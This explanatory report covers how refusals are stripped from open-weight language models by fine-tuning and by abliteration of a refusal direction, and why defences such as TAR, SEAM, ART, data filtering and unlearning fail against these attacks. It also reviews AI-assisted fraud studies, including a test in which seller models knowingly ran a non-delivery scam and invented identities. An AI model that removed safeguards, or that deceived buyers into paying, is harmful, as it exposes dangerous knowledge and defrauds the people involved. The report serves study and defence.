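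The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused five. The training examples didn't cover copyright, but the altered model refused only about 12 of 103 copyright requests, so the training had weakened refusals in general. Scores on two standard tests of ability rose by about one percentage point.

The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the computing cost of removing refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at under $2.50, for 45 minutes' work. It estimated that the computing time needed had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copy of the model.

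Some models lack refusals because they were never trained to refuse. Developers often release a base model, which has been through pretraining but hasn't yet learned to behave as an assistant. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes a model whose makers started with a base model from the French company Mistral. They trained it on conversations with the safety content deliberately removed, so it learned to be helpful without learning to refuse.

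### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version on its own computers. A dishonest customer can use this service to train away refusals.

In *Illusory Safety* (2025), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could remove refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning. They scored the models' answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully, specifically and convincingly an answer complies with a harmful request. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request and none scored above 0.06. Afterwards, all of them scored above 0.80, even though OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers'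 training data.

Murphy and colleagues argue that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks. Toh and Jain point out that because the company still runs the altered model, it can also detect the misuse and withdraw access.

Only Anthropic limited fine-tuning to its cheap tier; OpenAI and Google also offered it for more expensive models. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Haiku its "fastest and most cost-effective model". AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, as the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude.

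These services have since shrunk. In 2026, Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's service was still the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune, according to Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere. Anthropic retired that model in April, according to the model directory entry *Claude Haiku 3*. OpenAI closed its service to new users and then to inactive ones, according to Tessl, a developer-tools company. OpenAI plans to stop allowing new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, according to the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

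The OpenAI models still open to fine-tuning are also old. An April 2026 forum answer, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), noted that OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). A person who wants a capable model without refusals now has little reason to use these services, since the best open-weight models are newer and nobody monitors a private copy.

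### The refusal direction

Fine-tuning changes a model by trial and error, without the person doing it needing to know where refusals come from. The second method began with research into where they come from.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. The model's internal state can be treated as a point in space, with these numbers as its coordinates. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average point for harmful requests with the average point for harmless ones. They call the direction from one to the other the refusal direction.

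A request inside a model is like a point on a map. The further north the point is, the more strongly the model leans towards refusing, while its east–west position reflects everything else about the request. Harmful requests land in the north, so the model refuses them, and it would also refuse a harmless request that someone moved north. If someone flattened the map into a single east–west line, the model could no longer tell which requests to refuse, but it would keep all the east–west information. A real model has thousands of other dimensions, so it loses very little when one is removed.

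Arditi and colleagues tested both changes on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction sharply reduced the models' refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The two results show that the direction helps to cause refusals.

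The researchers then made the change permanent by adjusting the weights so that no layer could produce activity along that direction. This edit, now called abliteration, requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. It cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The edit worked better on some models than on others. On the HarmBench test, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 62.9% without a system prompt. The edited Qwen 72B complied with almost 80% either way. As with Haiku, the figures without a system prompt are more relevant to misuse.

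Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists, but they caution that they don't know what it represents. It could represent refusal itself or a related idea such as harm or danger.

### Several kinds of refusal

Later research suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this work, describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusals. Another study, by Zhao and colleagues, found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still register that a request is harmful, as Rodríguez and colleagues' models did when they had tools.

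In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests. Some sets contained dangerous requests, some contained requests that lacked necessary information, and some contained requests for things a language model can't do. The directions clearly differed, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

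Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from a statement of policy to a request for more details.

The directions differed more in their effects when Joad and colleagues erased them. Erasing the direction for safety refusals removed most of those refusals, along with most mistaken refusals of harmless requests. But the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A criminal would have little reason to remove the remaining refusals, because a model that asks for missing information is more useful than one that guesses. Erasing a direction calculated from all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind.

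### What removal costs in ability

Arditi and colleagues ran the same tests on the original and edited models. The table shows the largest model from each family, with the original model's score first.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
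| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, but every model did slightly worse on a test of avoiding falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test overlaps with refusal, since it includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

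Fine-tuning does more damage than weight editing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), also from FAR.AI, tested how well altered Llama models answered harmless trivia questions in their own words. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while weight editing made almost no difference. The loss from fine-tuning didn't show up in multiple-choice tests, the kind Lermen and colleagues used, so their altered model may have lost more than its scores suggest.

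*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD 2026) is the broadest test so far. It covered 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened, and nine ways of altering them, eight of which were forms of fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and method, the researchers tried about 40 settings and kept the most harmful version that lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

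All 21 models had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. This doesn't quite show that every model became harmful "without losing ability", because the rule allowed some loss and the researchers measured ability with 560 questions from one test. The rule also excluded some models that were too damaged to be of much use. When Hossain and colleagues ignored it and sought only the highest harmfulness score, one method cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59% to 18%.

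All 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a smaller trial of two larger models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen reached 0.88 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

### Larger models expose more

A model without refusals is still limited by its knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in danger between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. They estimated danger by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complied with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related science.

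Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. If both complied 95% of the time, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give scores of 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger one.

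Those scores understate the difference between the models, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy on four-option questions. The small model scored 30 percentage points above guessing and the large one 60, so by this measure, removing refusals could expose about twice as much knowledge in the large model.

With their safeguards on, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only this version would therefore miss almost all of the added danger of a larger model. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

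The measure is crude, because the science questions were harmless in themselves and a model that can answer them may still fail at a practical task. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, though the gap grew with model size in both.

Removing refusals exposes the least in the smallest models. That is reassuring for a 2-billion-parameter model on a laptop, but less reassuring for cheap models in general. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, is near the top of the size range that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, and it belongs to a much newer and more capable generation.

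### Altered models on Hugging Face

Most people who use a model without refusals don't have to remove the refusals themselves, because they can download a finished copy from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The site listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an American public radio report. New tools that automate the removal, and can finish it in minutes, probably explain much of the growth.

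Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their guardrails. This count includes models tagged only as "uncensored", so it isn't directly comparable with the May figure.

Both figures count uploads, which are a poor guide to how many different models exist or how many people use them. One altered model may be uploaded several times in different formats, but a search for tags misses any altered model that its maker didn't label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a way to find unlabeled models by tracing which models and training data each upload was built from.

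The tags also don't guarantee that the removal worked. The uploader of one altered version of GLM-5.3, the larger relative of GLM-5.3-Flash, claims it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, because its maker may not have designed it for those purposes. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the uploader still had other unrestricted models on the site in November, and that other people openly advertised their models for attacks. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed only that model.

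Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing copies with the safeguards already removed to everyone is different. The difference probably matters most for large models. A small model is easy to alter at home, but Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't edit the 405-billion-parameter Llama even with eight data-centre processors. An already altered copy saves the user that step, though running it still takes powerful hardware.

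Nobody knows how most of these copies are used, because they run on private machines. The evidence of misuse in WYSU's report is anecdotal. For example, several people on X described using uncensored models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives.

### Why people say they want them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the automated removal tools, claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). The privacy that hides misuse also makes this claim impossible to check. Weidmann also argues on political grounds that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask a model.

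Some uses of unrestricted models are easier to defend. Woodward accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws, according to 何. In WYSU's report, the head of the AI security company Alice said that the models help catch criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher said that police could use them to simulate attacks.

Other users want to escape refusals of harmless requests. *when guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent accidentally attacked the site during a test in 2026, and guardrails stopped other closed models from helping with the defence. An open model helped instead. The letter doesn't say that anyone had altered that model, so the case is better evidence for having open-weight models available than for removing their refusals.

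Security professionals can sometimes use a programme for approved users, such as OpenAI's, instead of an altered model. This doesn't help people who don't get approval or who can't send confidential data to an outside company.

Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, told reporters that the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and that their makers lose control of them on release. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, is undecided. 何 reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions. Abliteration isn't precise enough for that. In Joad and colleagues' tests, the edit that ended mistaken refusals of harmless requests also removed most refusals of dangerous ones.

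## Can open-weight models be made to keep their safeguards?

Developers can make an open-weight model's safeguards harder to remove, but no published method withstands every known attack. One strategy is to train the model so that attempts to remove its refusals fail. The other is to make sure it lacks dangerous knowledge, so that someone who removes its refusals gains little. The most durable results so far come from filtering biology out of the training data.

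Neither strategy can make it impossible to remove safeguards, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. Defenders therefore try to make removal require more data and computing power while keeping the model useful.

### Training a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each calculated to bring the model's answers closer to the training examples.

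In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks on a model's safeguards during training. TAR fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. It repeats this process hundreds of times. It also penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text, because otherwise it could make the model tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers.

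The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured success in each rehearsal. When they tried to maximise the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attack soon recovered. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token worked much better. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported that it could resist hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They didn't test jailbreaks, and they assumed that the attacker had a limited budget.

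*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a different approach, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. SEAM trains the model until the parameter changes that would improve harmful answers and those that would improve ordinary ones point in opposing directions, so a step towards harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse. It also moves the model further from harmful answers at the start, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. In the researchers' tests, weak attacks achieved little and strong ones left the model producing nonsense. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), left open whether someone could design an attack that avoids this damage.

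Studies differ on how much these defenses reduce a model's general ability. Wang and colleagues found that SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 45.8% to 45.0%. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied both methods to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Its score fell from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and to 47.4% with TAR. Guessing gives 25%, so TAR removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

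### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning, but a model that already has harmful knowledge can reveal it without further training. Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, including abliteration. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B without an attack and under the most successful one.

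| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

Kuo and colleagues report that success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across model sizes and families. The exception was TAR on HarmBench, where 29% of requests succeeded before any attack. SEAM probably did badly because its trap depends on the path fine-tuning takes through the parameters, which abliteration doesn't follow.

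The highest rates come from repeated attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. With a single version chosen in advance, the rate for SEAM was 84% on AdvBench but 8% on HarmBench. The higher figures are realistic for a determined attacker, who can keep trying on a private copy, while the lower ones better describe someone who downloads one already edited copy.

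TAR appears stronger, but its results vary widely. For abliteration on HarmBench, the paper reports a success rate of 33% in one place and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, the rate was 26% in the main experiment and 83% in a later comparison using the same base model. Some of TAR's apparent protection may also come from damage to the model's general ability, as probably happened with the heavily pruned models.

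Kuo and colleagues then built a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, in this case abliteration. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still had a success rate of about 77%. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall result, with rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Both were still far above the 13% for an ordinary model that nobody had attacked. ART can also make a model less helpful. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had refused no harmless requests refused 11% of them after ART.

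Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found the same weakness in another defence against abliteration. Their specially trained models still refused 89% to almost 100% of test questions after abliteration, while models with plain refusal training refused none. But eight steps of fine-tuning cut refusals to 20% or less in both groups. Training a model to resist one attack therefore gives little assurance that it will resist others, and attackers can choose one the developer didn't train against.

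### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They measured the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens. More than 90% of documents passed this check. The strictest version discarded the rest. For the final stage of training, a lighter version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

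On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers measured no loss of ability outside biology. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, so an honest customer is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

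Ten thousand steps is still a modest attack, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing time. They took their material from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that had cost over $200,000 to create. But an attacker might get some of the data from another model, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did when they trained a Llama model on Claude's answers about chemistry.

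A person can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented the models from using the abstract in this way. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

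This limit matters for agent pipelines, where much of a cheap model's job is reading supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document with a search tool may not need the model much. But finding that document can be the hard part. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do. A model that knows biology might likewise search better than one that doesn't, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering could therefore still hinder an attacker whose model has web access.

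### Removing a capability after training

Developers have to filter training data before they know what the finished model can do, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again. Removing a dangerous capability after a test has found it, which researchers call unlearning, would be much cheaper.

Proud and Fram, who work at the company Reflection, set three requirements for a method of removing dangerous capabilities: it had to remove the capability, withstand fine-tuning and abliteration, and leave related skills intact. They tested existing methods on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as Perl programming and geography facts. No method met all three requirements.

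Some models retained knowledge that they no longer stated. Two altered versions of Qwen3-8B refused all 159 geography questions, but when Proud and Fram asked them to judge candidate answers, the models picked the right one 90.8% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96.2% for the unaltered model. A weaker model had generated the lists. Across all 159 facts, its own most common answers were right about as often as the altered models' choices, so an attacker would have gained little from extracting the knowledge this way.

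Removing the ability to program in Perl was hard to control. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of problems the model solved fell slowly from 93.9% to 45.5%, then dropped to 11.4% within six training steps. In later runs, Proud and Fram tried to stop training once the model had lost enough of its Perl. Three of five runs did too much damage to the model's ability to program in Bash before reaching that point. When Bash was added to the material the model was meant to retain, all five new runs still damaged that ability too early.

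Editing a single layer did less damage to other skills than broader edits, which were hard to stop before they exceeded the damage limits. All five single-layer runs reached the target within those limits, but training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in every case.

Edits that change a model's parameters only slightly can also disappear when the developer saves the model. Developers often train with 32 bits per parameter and release a 16-bit copy, and the rounding can erase them. With two unlearning methods, the measured effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer who tests the model only before saving it could easily overestimate how much knowledge is gone.

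Proud and Fram also tried four ways of locating the parameters responsible for a capability before editing them, but none worked clearly better than untargeted editing. They conclude that developers can't rely on unlearning alone to argue that an open-weight model is safe. That conclusion is limited because they used programming languages as stand-ins for dangerous skills, and a specialised weapons skill might be easier to separate from related skills than Perl is from Bash.

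### Why biology is easier to filter than fraud or hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model can't easily infer which mutations made a virus spread between mammals, so removing the papers that report them leaves a gap in its knowledge. Filtering works less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Models trained on data filtered for toxic content didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

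Fraud needs very little specialised knowledge. A fake payment reminder can be word for word the same as a real one, and only the sender's identity and intention make it a crime. To stop a model from writing one, a developer would have to remove its ability to write business letters, which would make the model useless to most customers.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. Details of a particular software flaw are precise knowledge, but finding and exploiting new flaws takes the same programming skills that defenders use to repair them. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering, and the damage to Bash shows how hard it can be to separate even two programming languages. A developer can leave hacking tasks out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, but anyone who has the weights can train the model on them later.

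For fraud, the main protection left inside an open-weight model is therefore its refusals, which are also the easiest part to remove.

### What remains unsolved

In a survey, Casper and colleagues found that defences usually resist tampering less well than claimed when outsiders test them. Developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but independent attackers have generally needed no more than several hundred training steps to defeat the defences. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. The survey also describes tamper-resistant protection against information supplied in the prompt as an unaddressed problem. Casper and colleagues aren't sure developers can ever build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder attackers, since even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

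Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3-Flash, reach similar conclusions about the technology in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They rate data filtering among the most durable defences, but say that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

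Newer methods aim to close some of these gaps. One confines a dangerous subject to a separate part of the model during training so the developer can withhold that part at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method intended to stop a released model from later learning a chosen capability, even from clean data.

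No public study has shown that any of these defences works reliably on a frontier-scale open-weight model. The main experiments on TAR, SEAM, ART, filtering and unlearning used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion. Casper and colleagues cite one evaluation that found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is much larger than the models in those experiments, though they suggest that the details of the filter may matter. By 2025, several leading developers had said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

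Larger models may also need stricter filters. They can often learn more from fewer examples, so a large model could learn from the few documents a filter misses, even if a small one would not. Casper and colleagues consider this an open question.

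## What have cheap and open models added to fraud?

Cheap and open models have cut the cost of conversing with fraud victims to almost nothing. In experiments, models that anyone can download collected payments from simulated victims for less than a cent each. But the scammers researchers have interviewed mostly use ChatGPT, and people still handle the final theft and laundering.

Cheap models suit fraud because much of it is ordinary conversation in large volumes. Each message takes little skill, and most fail. Until recently, fraudsters had to pay or force people to write the messages.

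### Phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to that person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could carry out spear phishing without human help. GPT-4o searched the web for each target's work and interests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for an email written by human experts. The share was 56% for automated emails that a person could correct and 12% for ordinary spam.

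The study had 101 participants in four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models and the experts. The participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and had stated their field of work, which made them easier to research and perhaps more likely to click.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to send 108 older volunteers one to three AI-written phishing emails each. Twelve people (11%) clicked. Emails from Meta's models got eight clicks from 91 messages, while those from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's got none from 73. Twelve clicks are too few to rank the models, particularly as the emails used different templates. The study included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI fools older people more often than ordinary phishing does.

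Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profit from spear phishing. They assumed that a successful theft brings in $136, an industry figure, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft. They took the 2.35% from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud. The table applies their assumptions to a single email, with human time priced at the average American wage.

| | Human expert | Automated |
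|---|---|---|
| Expected takings | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Human time | $17.27 (30 minutes) | $0.58 (1 minute) |
| Other costs | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| **Profit or loss** | **−$15.55** | **$1.09** |

Nearly all the gain comes from saving human time. The models accounted for four of the five cents in other costs, so even free models would raise the profit by less than 4%.

A model's price matters more when few recipients click. About 4.5% of the emails to older volunteers got a click. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, an email would bring in about 14 cents. A minute of a person's time would cost four times as much, so the campaign would make money only if nobody checked the emails and the model cost very little. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey of how people judge simulated phishing messages, cautions that a lower cost doesn't make every message equally convincing.

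### Conversations that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust. The other 13% handled theft, money laundering, technology and management.

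To test whether a model could build that trust, the researchers had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. They reported trusting the agent more. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent about ten and four people, respectively. The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners also had only six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

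Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a mid-priced model, wrote the agent's messages, while GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations. Gressel and colleagues didn't try a small model. Their software handled some tasks that a weaker model might find hard, such as tracking what the volunteer had said on previous days.

Outer safeguards may not catch this kind of scam, because friendly messages contain nothing to block. The researchers ran 250 machine-written romance-baiting dialogues through three moderation tools. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax-scam dialogues but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, and it flagged that 2% for harmless remarks. The other two tools also failed to correctly identify any romance-baiting dialogues.

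### Which models will run a scam?

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), from the security company F-Secure, compared cheap and expensive current models using a common scam on second-hand marketplaces. In this scam, the seller offers an item for free, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. Ten models played the seller, with plain instructions that didn't mention a scam. Each model also played the buyers, who ranged from trusting to guarded. The table shows the results of each model's 120 conversations, 30 of them with the guarded buyer.

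| Seller | Open weights | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Guarded buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 104 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 102 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 99 | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Yes | 92 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | No | 90 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | Yes | 89 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
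| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 78 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Yes | 58 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 25 | 7 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | No | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Open models collected the most payments, but the results did not split neatly between open and closed models. Meta's open Muse Spark warned the buyer in almost half of its conversations, and the closed GPT-6.1 Sol Pro did about as well for the scammer as Qwen3.8, the small model that Gu and Lin used as a sub-agent.

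The models differed most clearly with the guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person before paying. All 50 payments from this buyer went to open models, often after the model had invented a name or phone number. Sonnet and Sol Pro almost always agreed to payment on delivery instead. This protected the buyer even though neither model refused, so refusal rates would not have shown the difference.

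The scam was cheap to run with any of the models. The seller's messages cost less than half a cent per payment with DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen, and about 13 cents with Opus. The fee was $35 or $70, so a scammer would choose a model based on how readily it complies rather than on its price.

These results don't predict how often real people would pay. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and a model that plays a gullible buyer makes itself look like a better scammer. The sellers' instructions also never said that the furniture didn't exist, so a seller could think the job was honest. In one conversation, Sonnet reasoned that "I do intend to deliver". Sellers recognised the scam in 472 conversations but didn't always stop, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them.

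### Would a small model do?

The marketplace test suggests that a 27-billion-parameter model is enough for a short scam. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested even smaller models on harder requests in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). They asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 6, where 1 is a refusal, 4 is ready-to-use material, and 6 is a tool that carries out the fraud almost by itself.

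Most answers offered little help to a criminal, and only 5.6% scored 4 or higher. The figure was 22.5% for the two models whose refusals had been removed. One of these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave the most usable answers when the requests sounded innocent. Its predicted average score was 3.26, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mai and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size.

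In another test, the original version of the same Llama was far less useful for fraud. *GuardPhish* (2026) ran eight open-weight models offline on 800 phishing prompts. Llama 3.1 8B produced usable material for 2.5% to 33.5% of prompts, depending on whether they concerned email, text messages, phone calls or websites. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small did so for 44.5% to 85.5%. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that refusals limited the small Llama more than lack of skill did, and that a model's size matters less for fraud than whether it refuses.

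Producing a single useful answer is easier than keeping up a consistent conversation for weeks, and none of these studies tested whether a small model could sustain a romance scam.

### What scammers use

From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish the tone of their messages, translate them into the victim's language, and draft replies from pasted chat history. Some groups were also trying out machine-written greetings for first contact and tools that let one worker answer several victims at once. None of the 34 reported a scam that ran without people.

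Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The managers were probably thinking of hosted chatbots, because a private copy of an open-weight model wouldn't send data to its developer. So even these large, organised groups seem to have made little use of private models at the time of the interviews.

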